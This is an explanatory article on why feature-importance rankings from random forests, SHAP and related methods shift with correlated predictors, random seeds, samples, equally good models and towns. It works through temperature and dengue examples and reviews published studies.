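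Suppose that, of 200 weeks, 80 have hot days and warm nights, 80 have cool days and cool nights, 20 have hot days and cool nights, and 20 have cool days and warm nights. Only daytime temperature affects the disease, with 40 cases in each hot week and 10 in each cool one. Without weights, weeks with warm nights average 34 cases and weeks with cool nights average 16, so minimum temperature looks like a good predictor. The formula gives weeks in the two larger groups a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and weeks in the two smaller groups a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Both averages become 25, so splitting on minimum temperature would not improve the predictions.

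The weights make the estimates depend heavily on a few unusual weeks. By a standard formula, the effective sample size falls from 200 to 128 in this example. If only 10 of the 200 weeks were mixed, each would have a weight of 10 and the effective sample size would be 38. Fröhlich and colleagues therefore cap the weights to keep the effective sample size above a chosen minimum, which was 25% of the actual sample size in their simulations. Stronger correlation makes the weights more necessary, but it also makes the cap more likely to apply, which leaves some of the correlation in place. The cap would apply in the second case, where 38 is only 19% of 200.

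The benefit of weighting depended on sample size and predictor type. In the earlier simulation where a noise predictor stood in for two real ones, weighting with 5,000 observations raised the separation score from 0.417 to 0.999 for predictors with only three possible values, but to 0.656 for continuous ones. With 500 observations, the score reached 0.547 for continuous predictors and did not improve for the others. The smaller gains are more relevant because temperatures are continuous and many disease studies have only a few hundred weeks of data.

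Weighting did better in simulations where the outcome was high only if both real predictors exceeded a threshold. With 500 observations, it raised the separation score for continuous predictors from 0.629 to 0.959. A disease that occurs only with both hot days and warm nights might behave like this. In all the simulations, the weighted forests predicted new data about as well as ordinary ones, and the share of variance explained differed by at most 0.018.

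### Sharing the signal through independent components

Du and colleagues propose disentangled feature importance for analysts who want to credit every predictor that carries the signal. The method converts the predictors into independent components and scores each component. It then distributes these scores among the original predictors according to how strongly each predictor varies with each component.

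If the predictors are normally distributed and the effects are linear, the usual symmetric conversion divides the explained variance exactly. In the running example, each temperature gets 0.175 and humidity gets 0.16, the same as their Shapley shares of explained variance. The method is practical with many predictors because it does not require a separate model for each subset of predictors or an estimate of how each predictor is distributed given the others.

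But the scores depend on the conversion. In a sequential conversion, the minimum temperature could be the first component, with only the leftover parts of the other two temperatures as the second and third. The minimum then scores 0.49 and the other two about 0.40 each, because both vary closely with the first component. All three score far above humidity, and their scores add up to more than twice the variance that temperature explains. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their method defines a family of scores and that changing the conversion changes what the score measures. They also warn that a high score is no reason to keep a predictor in the model, since near-copies can all score high.

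### Adding up contributions in additive models

Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, propose a group score for models that add up a separate curve for each predictor. They sum the contributions of the group's members for each observation, take the absolute value of that sum, and average the results over all observations. The score requires no shuffling or retraining, and the analyst can define groups after training and let them overlap. In their tests, it was about ten times as fast as grouped permutation importance.

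In the running example, humidity scores 0.32 and each temperature scores 0.20, but the temperatures score 0.58 as a group. A group scores lower when its members have opposite effects. If a prediction rises by one unit with the maximum temperature and falls by one unit with the minimum, each temperature scores 0.80 alone but the pair scores only 0.36. The low group score is reasonable because the prediction depends only on the daily range, which varies much less than either temperature.

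Bosschieter and colleagues applied the score to 1,396 visits by 521 adolescents to see which kinds of information predicted a symptom of depression. Life events and trauma formed the most important group, although only five of its predictors were among the top 20 individually. Many of the group's predictors were correlated, which split the importance among them. Grouped permutation importance produced the same top two groups but ranked neuropsychological tests fifth instead of third.

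A model trained on only the top three of the nine groups was almost as accurate as one trained on all nine, even though the other six had substantial scores. A group can therefore contribute substantially to the model's predictions, which is what the score measures, even if leaving it out would reduce accuracy only slightly. The score also depends on how the model divides information that predictors share. The additive model in this study is designed to split this information evenly between highly correlated predictors, whereas other models may assign it all to one. This affects the individual scores far more than the group score, as long as the highly correlated predictors are in the same group.

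### The running example under every measure

The table compares the scores for a perfectly fitted formula with a weight of 0.25 for each temperature and 0.4 for humidity. The units differ between rows, so scores can be compared only within a row. For the SHAP rows, the group score adds the three temperatures' contributions for each week before taking the absolute value. The table leaves out local sample weighting, whose scores depend on the cap, and the method of Gerstorfer and colleagues, which has no group version.

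A single temperature scores higher than humidity in four rows and lower in six. The temperature group scores higher than humidity in all ten.

| Measure | One temperature | Humidity | All three temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained without other predictors | 0.490 | 0.16 | 0.525 |
| Impurity importance | 0.175 | 0.16 | 0.525 |
| Permutation importance | 0.125 | 0.32 | 1.05 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, independent | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
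| Mean absolute SHAP, correlation-respecting | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Shapley share of explained variance | 0.175 | 0.16 | 0.525 |
| Conditional permutation importance | 0.018 | 0.32 | 1.05 |
| Drop-column importance | 0.009 | 0.16 | 0.525 |
| Disentangled importance, symmetric conversion | 0.175 | 0.16 | 0.525 |
| Mean absolute contribution in an additive model | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

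## Why rankings change when the sample or the model changes

The scores in the table above come from known correlations and a perfectly fitted formula, but a real study has one sample of weeks and one fitted model. Even within a single town, its ranking could have been different with another random seed, other weeks of data, or another model that predicts equally well.

### The random seed

A random seed is the number that starts a program's sequence of random draws. In a random forest, these draws determine which observations each tree trains on and which predictors are available at each split. Permutation importance also uses random draws to shuffle each predictor's values. Two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds can therefore produce different rankings.

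More trees reduce this variation, because a forest's score is an average over its trees, and the random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of items averaged. Suppose minimum temperature would score 0.01 higher than maximum temperature in an infinitely large forest, and the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.4 from tree to tree. With 500 trees, the random error of the gap is 0.4/√500 ≈ 0.018, and maximum temperature ranks higher in about 29% of runs. With 50,000 trees, the error is about 0.0018, and the order almost never changes.

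Each tree in a boosted model depends on the earlier ones, which causes the first-mover bias described above, so adding trees does not work the same way. The analyst has to train several models with different seeds and average them.

Wang, Yang and Luo (2016), in *An experimental study of the intrinsic stability of random forest variable importance*, ran random forests ten times on each of 19 data sets without changing the data or the settings. One of their measures averages the overlap between two runs' top predictor, top two, top three and so on, so that 1 means identical rankings. With 20,000 trees, all ten runs ranked 8 predictors identically from 1,484 observations. For 9 predictors and 240 observations, which is closer to a typical weather study, the overlap was 0.985 for permutation importance and 0.989 for impurity importance. These runs disagreed very little, since swapping only the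 bottom two of nine predictors would lower the overlap to 0.972. Agreement was much worse for gene data with thousands of predictors and at most about 200 patients, with overlaps between 0.73 and 0.91.

Wang and colleagues also report rank correlations that suggest much less stable rankings, such as 0.47 for a data set with 60 predictors and an overlap of 0.965. An overlap that high leaves room only for small changes of position, so an ordinary rank correlation could not be as low as 0.47, and the overlap is probably the better guide.

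Increasing the number of trees from 50 to 50,000 improved agreement between rankings, with diminishing returns, but agreement was still imperfect for most data sets. Changing mtry made little difference. The rankings generally changed more when Wang and colleagues left out a different tenth of the data each time than when they changed only the seed. Any two of those reduced data sets shared eight ninths of their observations, whereas a new study of the same town in later years would share no observations with the original.

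### The sample of weeks

A linear model shows how much the choice of weeks can matter. Suppose two standardised temperatures have true weights of 0.5 and 0.3, the noise has a variance of 1, and the analyst has 208 independent weeks, or four years of data. The regression puts the temperatures in the wrong order if the estimated gap between their weights is negative. The true gap is 0.2, and its estimate has a standard error of

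√(2 / (n × (1 − r))),

where n is the number of weeks and r is the correlation between the temperatures.

| Correlation between the temperatures | Standard error of the gap | Chance of the wrong order | Weeks needed to reduce that chance to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 2% | 208 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 7% | 416 |
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 26% | 2,080 |
| 0.95 | 0.44 | 32% | 4,160 |

At a correlation of 0.95, the analyst would need 80 years of data to rank the two temperatures as confidently as four years would allow if they were uncorrelated. Only weeks when the temperatures differ help separate their effects, and at this correlation they rarely differ by much.

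The same 208 weeks give a precise estimate of the sum of the two weights. The true sum is 0.8, and the standard error of the estimate falls from 0.10 when the temperatures are uncorrelated to 0.07 when their correlation is 0.95. The analyst can be confident that warmth predicts the disease but have little idea which temperature should rank higher.

Real weeks are not independent, so they contain less information than this calculation assumes. Warm spells last for weeks, and so do outbreaks. Suppose the difference between the two temperatures has a correlation of 0.7 from one week to the next, and the noise does too. By a standard formula, the 208 weeks are then worth only

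208 × (1 − 0.7²)/(1 + 0.7²) = 71

independent ones. The chance of the wrong order rises from 2% to 12% for uncorrelated temperatures, and from 32% to 39% at a correlation of 0.95.

### Intervals for ranks

An analyst can estimate this uncertainty with the bootstrap by resampling the 208 weeks with replacement, as a random forest does for each tree, then training a new model, ranking the predictors, and repeating the process perhaps 1,000 times. If minimum temperature ranks between second and fifth in the middle 95% of the repeats, its rank interval is 2 to 5. With weekly weather, it is better to draw blocks of consecutive weeks, because drawing single weeks treats them as independent and usually makes the intervals too narrow.

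Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, proved that the standard bootstrap can mislead when the items in a ranking are nearly tied. Suppose two temperature predictors are exactly equal in importance, so each should rank first in half of all samples. In any one sample, chance puts one ahead, and it also tends to lead in the resamples, which are drawn from that sample. If its lead in the sample is two standard errors, it ranks first in about 98% of the resamples.

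If two predictors are equally important, the percentage of resamples in which a given one ranks ahead of the other is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 100, however large the sample is. In one study out of ten, one of the two would therefore rank ahead in more than 95% of the resamples by chance.

Hall and Miller show that drawing smaller resamples can fix this. If the analyst draws 52 weeks instead of 208, the standard error doubles, the same lead is only one standard error, and the leader ranks first in about 84% of the resamples. But smaller resamples also hide some real differences, and the analyst has to choose their size. Even the standard bootstrap often correctly identifies a predictor's plausible ranks, although it gets their probabilities wrong.

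*Confident Feature Ranking* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2023) tests every pair of predictors instead. It compares their scores observation by observation and adjusts the results for the number of tests. A predictor's best possible rank is then one more than the number of predictors that score significantly higher. Its worst possible rank is the total number of predictors minus the number that score significantly lower. In the running example, a large enough test set would show that humidity has a higher permutation score than every temperature, while the temperatures would usually remain tied. Humidity's rank interval would then be 1 to 1, and each temperature's would be 2 to 4.

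In their simulations, simple bootstrap intervals sometimes covered the true ranks less often than intended. Their own intervals were wider than necessary, covering all the true ranks almost 100% of the time against a target of 90%.

Neuhof and Benjamini also tried the method on bicycle rentals, calculating SHAP scores for a single XGBoost model on 1,000 different samples of 50 observations each. One ranking of the predictors appeared in 69.4% of the samples, and another, with month and working day in different positions, appeared in 29.1%. Only the observations used for the scores varied, so retraining the model on new data could have changed the ranking further.

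The method has also been adapted to cover training, by resampling the training data and fitting a new forest each time. The resulting intervals narrow as the analyst trains more forests, even if all the forests come from the same original data set. An interval based on thousands of retrained forests can therefore be very narrow even when the study has only four years of weather data.

### Equally good models

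Even unlimited data cannot determine the ranking when different models make identical predictions. Suppose average temperature is exactly half the sum of the minimum and maximum, and the outcome is that sum plus noise. The three formulas below give the same prediction for every real day. The table shows their permutation scores when the minimum and maximum each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9.

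| Formula | Minimum | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| minimum + maximum | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 × average | 0 | 0 | 7.6 |
| 3 × minimum + 3 × maximum − 4 × average | 18 | 18 | 30.4 |

The first formula assigns all the importance to the minimum and maximum temperatures, and the second assigns it all to the average. The third uses large positive and negative weights that cancel on real days, so its importance scores can be arbitrarily high. The formulas' predictions differ only on shuffled data, where the average is no longer halfway between the minimum and maximum, so no record of real weather could show which formula is right.

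Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) propose reporting a predictor's importance across all the good models instead of in just one. The analyst chooses a type of model and a reference model, then forms a Rashomon set of every model of that type whose error is at most a small amount above the reference model's. For each model in the set, the analyst divides the error after shuffling a predictor by the error before shuffling. The range from the lowest ratio to the highest is called model class reliance.

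A forecaster can drop a predictor with little loss of accuracy if even its highest importance among the good models is low. If even the lowest is high, every good model relies heavily on that predictor. The range between the lowest and highest is usually wide when predictors are nearly copies of each other.

In the running example, the best formula explains 68.5% of the variance, and a formula with only one temperature explains 65%. The table covers every weighted sum of the four predictors that explains at least 65%. It uses the rise in error instead of the ratio, to match the earlier permutation scores.

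| Shuffled predictor or group | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum temperature | about 0 | 1.0 |
| Humidity | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| All three temperatures together | 0.78 | 1.32 |

A single ranking doesn't show that minimum temperature can be useless in one good formula and far more important than humidity in another. It also doesn't show that the three temperatures together outrank humidity in every good formula, since the group's lowest score is above humidity's highest.

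The range of a predictor's importance across good models also depends on the sample. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 bootstrap resamples from a simulated data set of 124 observations and found every good decision tree for each one. The number of good trees per resample ranged from ten to more than ten thousand. One predictor's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample, which suggests that a good model could do without it, but from 0.33 to 0.36 in another, which suggests that every good model relies on it.

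Donnelly and colleagues therefore combine both kinds of uncertainty. For each resample, they score a predictor's importance in every good model, which gives a distribution of scores. They then average these distributions, giving each resample equal weight. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) recommends this approach because replacing even one observation can change an importance score.

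The combined distribution shows which scores are possible and which are typical, but what counts as typical depends on how many good models of each kind exist within the chosen model type. Adding another near-copy of temperature would create new good trees and change the distribution, even though the disease and the weather would be the same. The method also requires listing all the good models, which is feasible for small trees but not for a forest of 500 deep ones.

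### Dengue in Manila

The Manila dengue study shows what these problems can look like in practice. Carvajal and colleagues trained their models on 208 weeks of dengue and weather data from 2009 to 2012 and tested them on the 52 weeks of 2013.

The correlation with dengue in the same week was −0.45 for maximum temperature, −0.29 for average temperature and 0.10 for minimum temperature. Relative humidity had the strongest correlation, at 0.53. Average and maximum temperature had a correlation of more than 0.8 with each other. Over the study period, the mean of the average temperature was 27.91 °C, only 0.15 °C below the midpoint between the mean minimum and maximum, so the average probably added little information to the other two.

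The opposite signs for the maximum and minimum temperatures suggest that the daily temperature range matters. Weeks with cool days and warm nights tended to have more dengue. Cloudy, humid weather in the rainy season would produce these cool days and warm nights. The study did not include the daily range as a predictor.

Carvajal and colleagues compared a random forest, boosted trees, an additive model that fits a smooth curve for each predictor, and a seasonal time-series model that also uses past dengue levels. They fitted each method once with same-week weather and once with lagged weather. For the lagged version, they used the delay at which each variable correlated most strongly with dengue, which was 13 weeks for minimum temperature, 17 for average temperature and 18 for maximum temperature. The table shows which temperatures counted as important and the root mean squared error for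 2013.

| Method | Important temperatures, same week | Important temperatures, lagged | Error, same week | Error, lagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model | maximum | maximum | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Time-series model | maximum, minimum | average | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Random forest | all three | all three | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Boosted trees | maximum, average | maximum, average | 0.30 | 0.23 |

With lagged weather, three of the methods had errors between 0.21 and 0.23, but each selected a different set of temperatures. A reader might conclude from the additive model's results that only hot days matter, or from the forest's that minimum temperature matters too.

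Some of this disagreement comes from differing definitions of "important". For the additive and time-series models, "important" meant statistically significant. For the tree ensembles, it meant scoring above an equal share (100% divided by the number of predictors), which was 10% for same-week weather and 11% for lagged weather. This cut-off makes sense for the boosted trees, whose scores add up to 100%, but the forest's permutation scores don't have to, so more of its predictors could pass.

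Carvajal and colleagues also refitted the models without maximum temperature, average temperature or relative humidity. Leaving either temperature out of the additive model worsened a measure of fit that penalises extra predictors. Leaving any of the three out of the random forest did not reduce the error. Omitting the temperatures from the lagged data, or humidity from the same-week data, changed nothing, although all of them had passed the importance cut-off.

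The researchers took these results as evidence that the original models were suitable. The results also show that other predictors could replace some of the forest's "important" ones. This weakens the study's argument that, since leaving out humidity affected the models, humidity carries information independent of temperature and rain. Leaving it out apparently had no effect on the forest with same-week weather.

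Humidity and maximum temperature are the study's most trusted predictors because three of the four methods selected them in both data sets. Agreement across methods makes it less likely that the result depends on one algorithm. But all four methods used the same 208 weeks, which contain only four rainy seasons. If those seasons happened to favour maximum temperature over average temperature, every method would tend to produce the same error.

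### Averaging models before scoring them

An analyst who has trained ten models can calculate importance scores for each one and average the scores, or average the models' predictions and calculate importance scores for this combined model. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the combined model usually gives more accurate scores, but that the benefit depends on the importance measure.

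The benefit is large for drop-column importance. The full model and the model without the predictor both predict somewhat worse than an ideal model would, and these shortfalls distort the score. Averaging ten scores keeps the average distortion, while averaging predictions cancels some of the models' mistakes before the comparison. For squared error, the approximate result is

error of the combined model's score = error of the averaged scores × (c + (1 − c)/B) + sampling error,

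where B is the number of models and c is the correlation between their predictions. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.55, so the error that comes from unstable models is nearly halved. Combining models does not remove the sampling error.

Paillard and colleagues tested this on three simulated outcomes with 20 predictors, using random forests and neural networks. The combined models gave more accurate scores for drop-column importance and for SAGE, a Shapley method that divides a model's accuracy among its predictors. The combined models also ranked the predictors more consistently across different parts of the data.

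The researchers then used ten boosted-tree models to predict body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 people. The combined model explained 62% of the variance, compared with an average of 54% for the individual models. It also gave clearer scores to several proteins with known links to insulin and body fat. When the researchers averaged the ten models' scores instead, the error bars for these proteins largely overlapped zero.

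Combining the models made the predictions much more accurate but barely improved the permutation importance scores. Permutation importance compares the same model's performance before and after shuffling, so most of the model's error cancels out.

This finding may not apply to predictors that are nearly copies of each other. The correlations between predictors in these simulations were 0.3 at most, and the theory for permutation importance assumes that dependence is limited. When temperatures overlap, the choice between averaging the trees' scores and scoring the combined forest can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example, where each tree used only one of the three temperatures, averaging put maximum temperature just above humidity, while scoring the combined forest put it well below humidity.

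For SHAP values in the independent version, both approaches give the same result if the analyst averages each week's values across models before taking absolute values, because the SHAP value of an average prediction is the average of the individual models' SHAP values. DASH averages SHAP values across models, so it effectively explains a combined model too.

### When a stable ranking is wrong

A ranking can also be stable because the same error affects every sample. Suppose a disease depends only on minimum temperature, with a weight of 0.7, and maximum temperature has a correlation of 0.95 with the minimum. The station measures the maximum perfectly, but its minimum differs from the temperature that mosquitoes experience by a random error with 15% of the true minimum's variance. If the true minimum has a standard deviation of 2 °C, the typical error is about 0.8 °C.

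With unlimited data, a linear regression gives maximum temperature a permutation score of 0.32 and minimum temperature 0.17. Maximum temperature ranks first because it follows the true minimum more closely than the faulty measurement of the minimum does.

With 208 independent weeks and a noise variance of 1, the maximum ranks first in about 64% of samples, so the analyst might notice that the order is uncertain. With 20,800 weeks, the share rises to more than 99.9%. Changing the seed, drawing bootstrap resamples or averaging many models would not reveal the mistake, because every version of the analysis uses the same inaccurate minimum. To find it, the analyst would need other measurements, such as night temperatures recorded where the mosquitoes live.

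## Why rankings differ between towns

Minimum temperature can rank first in one town and maximum temperature in another even if a degree of warming has the same effect on the disease in both, because importance scores also depend on how the weather varies. Different rankings are therefore not enough to conclude that the disease responds to warm nights in one town and hot days in the other.

### The same response under different weather

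Suppose that in two towns, A and B,

cases = minimum temperature + maximum temperature + noise,

so one extra degree of either temperature adds one case a week. From the result of Gregorutti and colleagues, the permutation importance of each temperature in a perfectly fitted model is

2 × coefficient² × variance.

Both coefficients are 1, so only the variances matter.

| Town | Standard deviation of minimum | Standard deviation of maximum | Score of minimum | Score of maximum |
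|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 °C | 3 °C | 32 | 18 |
| B | 3 °C | 5 °C | 18 | 50 |

Minimum temperature ranks first in Town A because temperatures vary more at night than during the day there, so shuffling the minimums causes larger errors. In Town B, daytime temperatures vary more, so maximum temperature ranks first. Both rankings correctly describe how much the model's predictions depend on each variable, but neither measures the effect of a one-degree change, which is the same for both variables in both towns.

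Dividing each score by the predictor's variance in that town removes the difference between towns, because the result is 2 in all four cases. Rescaling the temperatures to a variance of 1 in each town would not remove it. The coefficients in Town A would become 4 and 3, and the scores would still be 32 and 18.

Drop-column scores also depend on the correlation between the temperatures. For a linear model with two predictors, *Reliable and scalable variable importance estimation via warm-start and early stopping* (2024) gives the score as

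coefficient² × (1 − ρ²) × variance,

where ρ is the correlation. The table applies this to Town A's standard deviations and changes nothing but the correlation. It also adds humidity, which is unrelated to the temperatures and contributes a variance of 2.5 to the case counts.

| Correlation between the temperatures | Minimum | Maximum | Humidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0 | 9.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 12.0 | 6.8 | 2.5 |
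| 0.8 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 0.95 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

Humidity ranks last at a correlation of 0.8, second at 0.9 and first at 0.95. The permutation scores would be 32, 18 and 5 in every row.

Correlation shrinks both temperature scores by the same factor here, so it cannot reverse their order. It can reverse the order when a third predictor is more strongly correlated with one temperature than with the other. Suppose minimum temperature, maximum temperature and humidity all have a variance of 1 and a coefficient of 1, and the two temperatures have a correlation of 0.5. If humidity has a correlation of 0.8 with the minimum and 0.5 with the maximum, the drop-column score is 0.35 for the minimum and 0.72 for the maximum. In a town where the two humidity correlations are swapped, the scores are swapped too.

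More data would not bring such rankings together. As *Feature Importance* (2023) notes, correlation changes the very quantity that drop-column and Shapley scores estimate.

*Decorrelated Variable Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2021) proposes a score that measures how much accuracy the model would lose without a predictor if that predictor were unrelated to the others. In the table above, the score would be 16 for the minimum and 9 for the maximum in every row. It still depends on the variances, so it would not reconcile the rankings for Towns A and B. It is also hard to estimate when the temperatures are strongly correlated, because it relies on extrapolation.

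### Other differences between towns

Distance from the sea affects how closely the two temperatures move together. Scheitlin (2013), in *The Maritime Influence on Diurnal Temperature Range in the Chesapeake Bay Area*, found that coastal stations had the smallest daily temperature ranges and that those ranges varied the least. The variation matters more here because a constant gap between day and night adds no information. If both temperatures have a standard deviation of 4 °C and the range has one of 1.5 °C, their correlation is 0.93. If the range's standard deviation is 3 °C, as it might be inland, the correlation is 0.72. In this example, with coefficients of 1, each temperature's drop-column score is 2.2 on the coast and 7.7 inland.

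A short record makes any ranking less certain. Hooker and Mentch found that it also makes forests more likely to overstate the importance of correlated predictors. Flores, Ruiz‐Vásquez and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Applying ranking techniques for estimating influence of Earth variables*, a study of errors in temperature forecasts at five places on four continents. They fitted a separate forest for each place and season, with 36 predictors and, at the one site whose counts they list, 220 to 238 weeks per season. Fifteen variables appeared twice, once as measured and once as a departure from normal. The best way of selecting predictors varied with place and season. But a simple regression predicted about as well as the forests, and they suspected the forests were overfitting, so some of the variation between places may be noise.

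Station quality can affect recorded maximum and minimum temperatures by different amounts. According to *Station Siting and U.S. Surface Temperature Trends*, instrument changes in the United States made recorded maximums too cool but minimums only slightly too warm. NCEI, the US climate data centre, adjusts its records for such artificial shifts, but raw station data may still contain them.

Even a small shift in the measurements can matter when predictors are strongly correlated. If the recorded maximum drops by 1 °C halfway through the data, the shift adds 0.25 to its variance, which is small compared with a total variance of 4. But if the maximum has a correlation of 0.95 with the minimum, the minimum accounts for all but 0.39 of the 4, and the shift obscures much of that remainder.

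Noise in the outcome does not change the expected permutation score of a perfectly fitted linear model, because it adds the same error before and after shuffling. In a real study, noise makes close rankings less certain and makes trees more likely to fit accidental patterns. Both problems are worse in small towns, because chance causes larger percentage changes in small case counts.

The choice of lags can change a ranking because weather and disease both follow the seasons. If two variables follow smooth yearly cycles that peak d weeks apart, their correlation is cos(2πd/52), which is 0.89 for a gap of four weeks and zero for a gap of 13. An analyst who tries enough lags can therefore find one at which almost any seasonal variable correlates strongly with the disease. If rain peaks in different months in two towns, the best lags will differ too, even if rain has no effect in either.

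### Dengue in three cities

Benedum, Shea and colleagues (2020), in *Weekly dengue forecasts in Iquitos, Peru; San Juan, Puerto Rico; and Singapore*, trained separate random forests for three cities and ranked the predictors by the percentage increase in squared error. They tested the forests on the last four years of each record, one year at a time, adding each year to the training data after testing on it.

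| | Iquitos | San Juan | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dengue record | 2000–2013 | 1990–2013 | 2000–2016 |
| Average weekly cases | 7.6 | 38.8 | 116.0 |
| Days with at least one missing weather measurement | 69.5% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Error of four-week forecasts without recent case data, relative to average cases | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

When the forests included recent case counts, earlier dengue levels were the strongest predictors for four-week forecasts. Without those counts, the leading predictors typically included population size, three- and four-year cycles and rainfall accumulated over several weeks. Peak daily rainfall and the average and variation of minimum temperature were among the leading predictors only in Iquitos, and air passenger arrivals only in Singapore.

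Air passenger arrivals could appear only in Singapore's ranking because the researchers collected arrival data only there.

Minimum temperature is harder to interpret. The hottest month is 3.4 °C warmer than the coolest in San Juan, compared with 1.9 °C in the other two cities. If seasonal variance alone decided the ranking, temperature would have been most likely to rank high in San Juan. Dengue in Iquitos might really depend more on warm nights, but the data there were also the weakest. With an average of 7.6 cases a week, random variation alone would be about √7.6 ≈ 2.8 cases, or 36% of the average, compared with 9% in Singapore. The forest's typical error in Iquitos was almost as large as the average number of cases.

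The researchers filled each missing measurement with the average of ten estimates based on the other data. Such averages tend to follow the other weather variables more closely than real measurements do, which could also change how the forest divides importance among the variables.

The models also included many nearly identical predictors, such as temperatures from weather stations and from a reconstruction of past weather, averaged over one to four weeks, for each of the previous 26 weeks. The strongest weather predictors typically had lags of more than 15 weeks. Benedum and colleagues think these associations most likely reflect the timing of seasonal cycles rather than a causal link. The differences in top-ranked predictors between the three cities are therefore weak evidence that dengue responds to different weather in each.

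### One crop model, different rankings

In *Cross-Validation Strategy Impacts the Performance and Interpretation of Machine Learning Models*, Sweet, Müller and colleagues (2023) trained random forests to predict simulated maize yields from 37 climate variables, using about 1.5 million combinations of place and year. The yields came from a crop model driven by past weather. Because the crop model used the same rules everywhere, different rules in different places can't explain differences in the rankings.

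The researchers varied only the cross-validation scheme, which is how an analyst divides data for training and testing. Each scheme divided the data into 20 parts, called folds, and used each fold once as the test data. One scheme assigned data to folds at random, while others grouped data by year, location or similar climate.

Rain in the second and third months after sowing was important under every scheme, but the rankings of other predictors changed. With random folds, sunlight in the third month before sowing ranked fifth of the 37 predictors. With folds grouped by climate, it fell to the bottom third, and sunlight in the third month after sowing ranked fifth instead. The grouped result is more plausible, since weather before sowing can affect this simulated crop only through the soil. The correlation between these two rankings was 0.71, compared with 0.99 between the rankings from random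 folds and from folds grouped by year.

The forests were nearly the same under each scheme, judging by their impurity scores. The rankings differed mainly because the researchers calculated permutation importance on different test data. For example, the importance of warm days rose with the average number of warm days in a fold, up to about 40 days, beyond which it varied. Heat could therefore rank differently in two regions even if their crops respond to weather in the same way.

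Sweet and colleagues also tested whether impossible weather combinations explained the difference between schemes. When they replaced ordinary shuffling with values that preserved many of the correlations, the ranking from random folds barely changed. They suggest instead that some predictors help only when the test data resemble the training data, so these predictors appear important with random folds but not with folds that have an unfamiliar climate.

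### When the response itself differs

Rankings can also differ between towns where mosquitoes respond to temperature in the same way, because the towns have different temperature ranges. If mosquitoes breed only when the minimum temperature is above 20 °C, the minimum can be very important in a town where nights range from 15 to 25 °C. It will have no importance in a town where nights never fall below 20 °C, because every night is warm enough for breeding.

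In November 2026, Arshad published an analysis of 25 years of satellite data on vegetation and land-surface temperature in three farming districts in Pakistan. In most cases, greener land was cooler, but the association weakened once vegetation passed a certain level, which varied with district and season. Vegetation would therefore be more useful for predicting temperature in a district where it is mostly below that level than in one where it is mostly above.

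The study compares the slopes and turning points of these curves between districts, but does not test whether importance rankings differ. Its results show that comparisons between districts need care, because several of the relationships changed between five-year periods within the same district. Two districts studied in different years could therefore appear to differ only because the periods were different.

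### What pooling towns does

An analyst with short records may combine several towns in one model. This adds data and covers a wider range of weather, but it mixes lasting differences between towns with changes over time within each town.

Suppose the minimum temperature averages 15 °C in one town and 22 °C in another, with a standard deviation of 2 °C in both. The cooler town averages 10 cases a week and the warmer one 40, only because more people live there. Temperature has no effect in either town. With equal numbers of weeks from each, a regression on the combined data gives a slope of 3.2 weekly cases per degree.

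A tree would produce a similar error. Splitting minimum temperature at 18.5 °C assigns about 96% of weeks to the correct town. Minimum temperature would receive a high importance score because it identifies the town, even though warm weeks in either town have no more disease than cool ones.

Pooling data from different towns can also increase the correlation between predictors. Suppose minimum and maximum temperature have a correlation of 0.7 and standard deviations of 2 °C within each town, and both average 7 °C higher in the warmer town. Their correlation in the combined data is then 0.93.

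Adding the town's name as a predictor helps, but at many splits the random forest's random draw of predictors leaves the name out, and temperature can still take its place. Subtracting each town's own average from its temperatures and case counts completely removes the lasting differences between towns. In the example, the regression would then correctly find no effect. However, the model can no longer detect an effect of long-term climate, such as whether warmer towns have more disease because they are warmer.

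The test data should match the question too. If random weeks from every town appear in both the training and test data, a predictor that identifies the town improves the test results. Holding out whole towns removes much of this advantage. In the crop study, the forest explained 82% of the variance with random folds but only 40% in years and regions it had not trained on.

### Testing whether a flip is real

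An analyst testing a difference between two towns should first use the same predictors, lags, years and software settings in both. When one town has far more cases, dividing each importance score by the variance of that town's outcome makes the scores easier to compare.

The next step is to measure how uncertain the reversal in rankings is. In each town, the analyst resamples whole years with replacement, retrains the model and subtracts maximum temperature's importance score from minimum temperature's. Years should begin in the low season so that no outbreak is split between two years. Both scores should be calculated on years left out of the resample, because otherwise the same week could appear in both training and test data. If the towns are close enough to share their weather, the analyst should draw the same years for both.

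Suppose the difference in importance between two predictors is 0.06 in one town and −0.05 in the other, each with a standard error of 0.05. The gap between the towns is 0.11, and if their errors are independent, its standard error is √(0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.07. The 95% interval runs from −0.03 to 0.25, which includes zero, so chance could explain why the ranking reverses. With four times as many years of data and the same gap, the standard errors would be about half as large and the interval would run from 0.04 to 0.18.

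This method needs a reasonably long record. Ignoring order, four years can produce only 35 different resamples, while 13 years can produce more than five million. Verdinelli and Wasserman explain that the usual intervals for drop-column scores can fail when a score is close to zero, as it often is for overlapping temperatures, and they recommend widening the intervals. For 208 independent weeks and an outcome variance of 1, their adjustment raises the standard error to at least 0.07, far more than each temperature's score of 0.009 in the running example.

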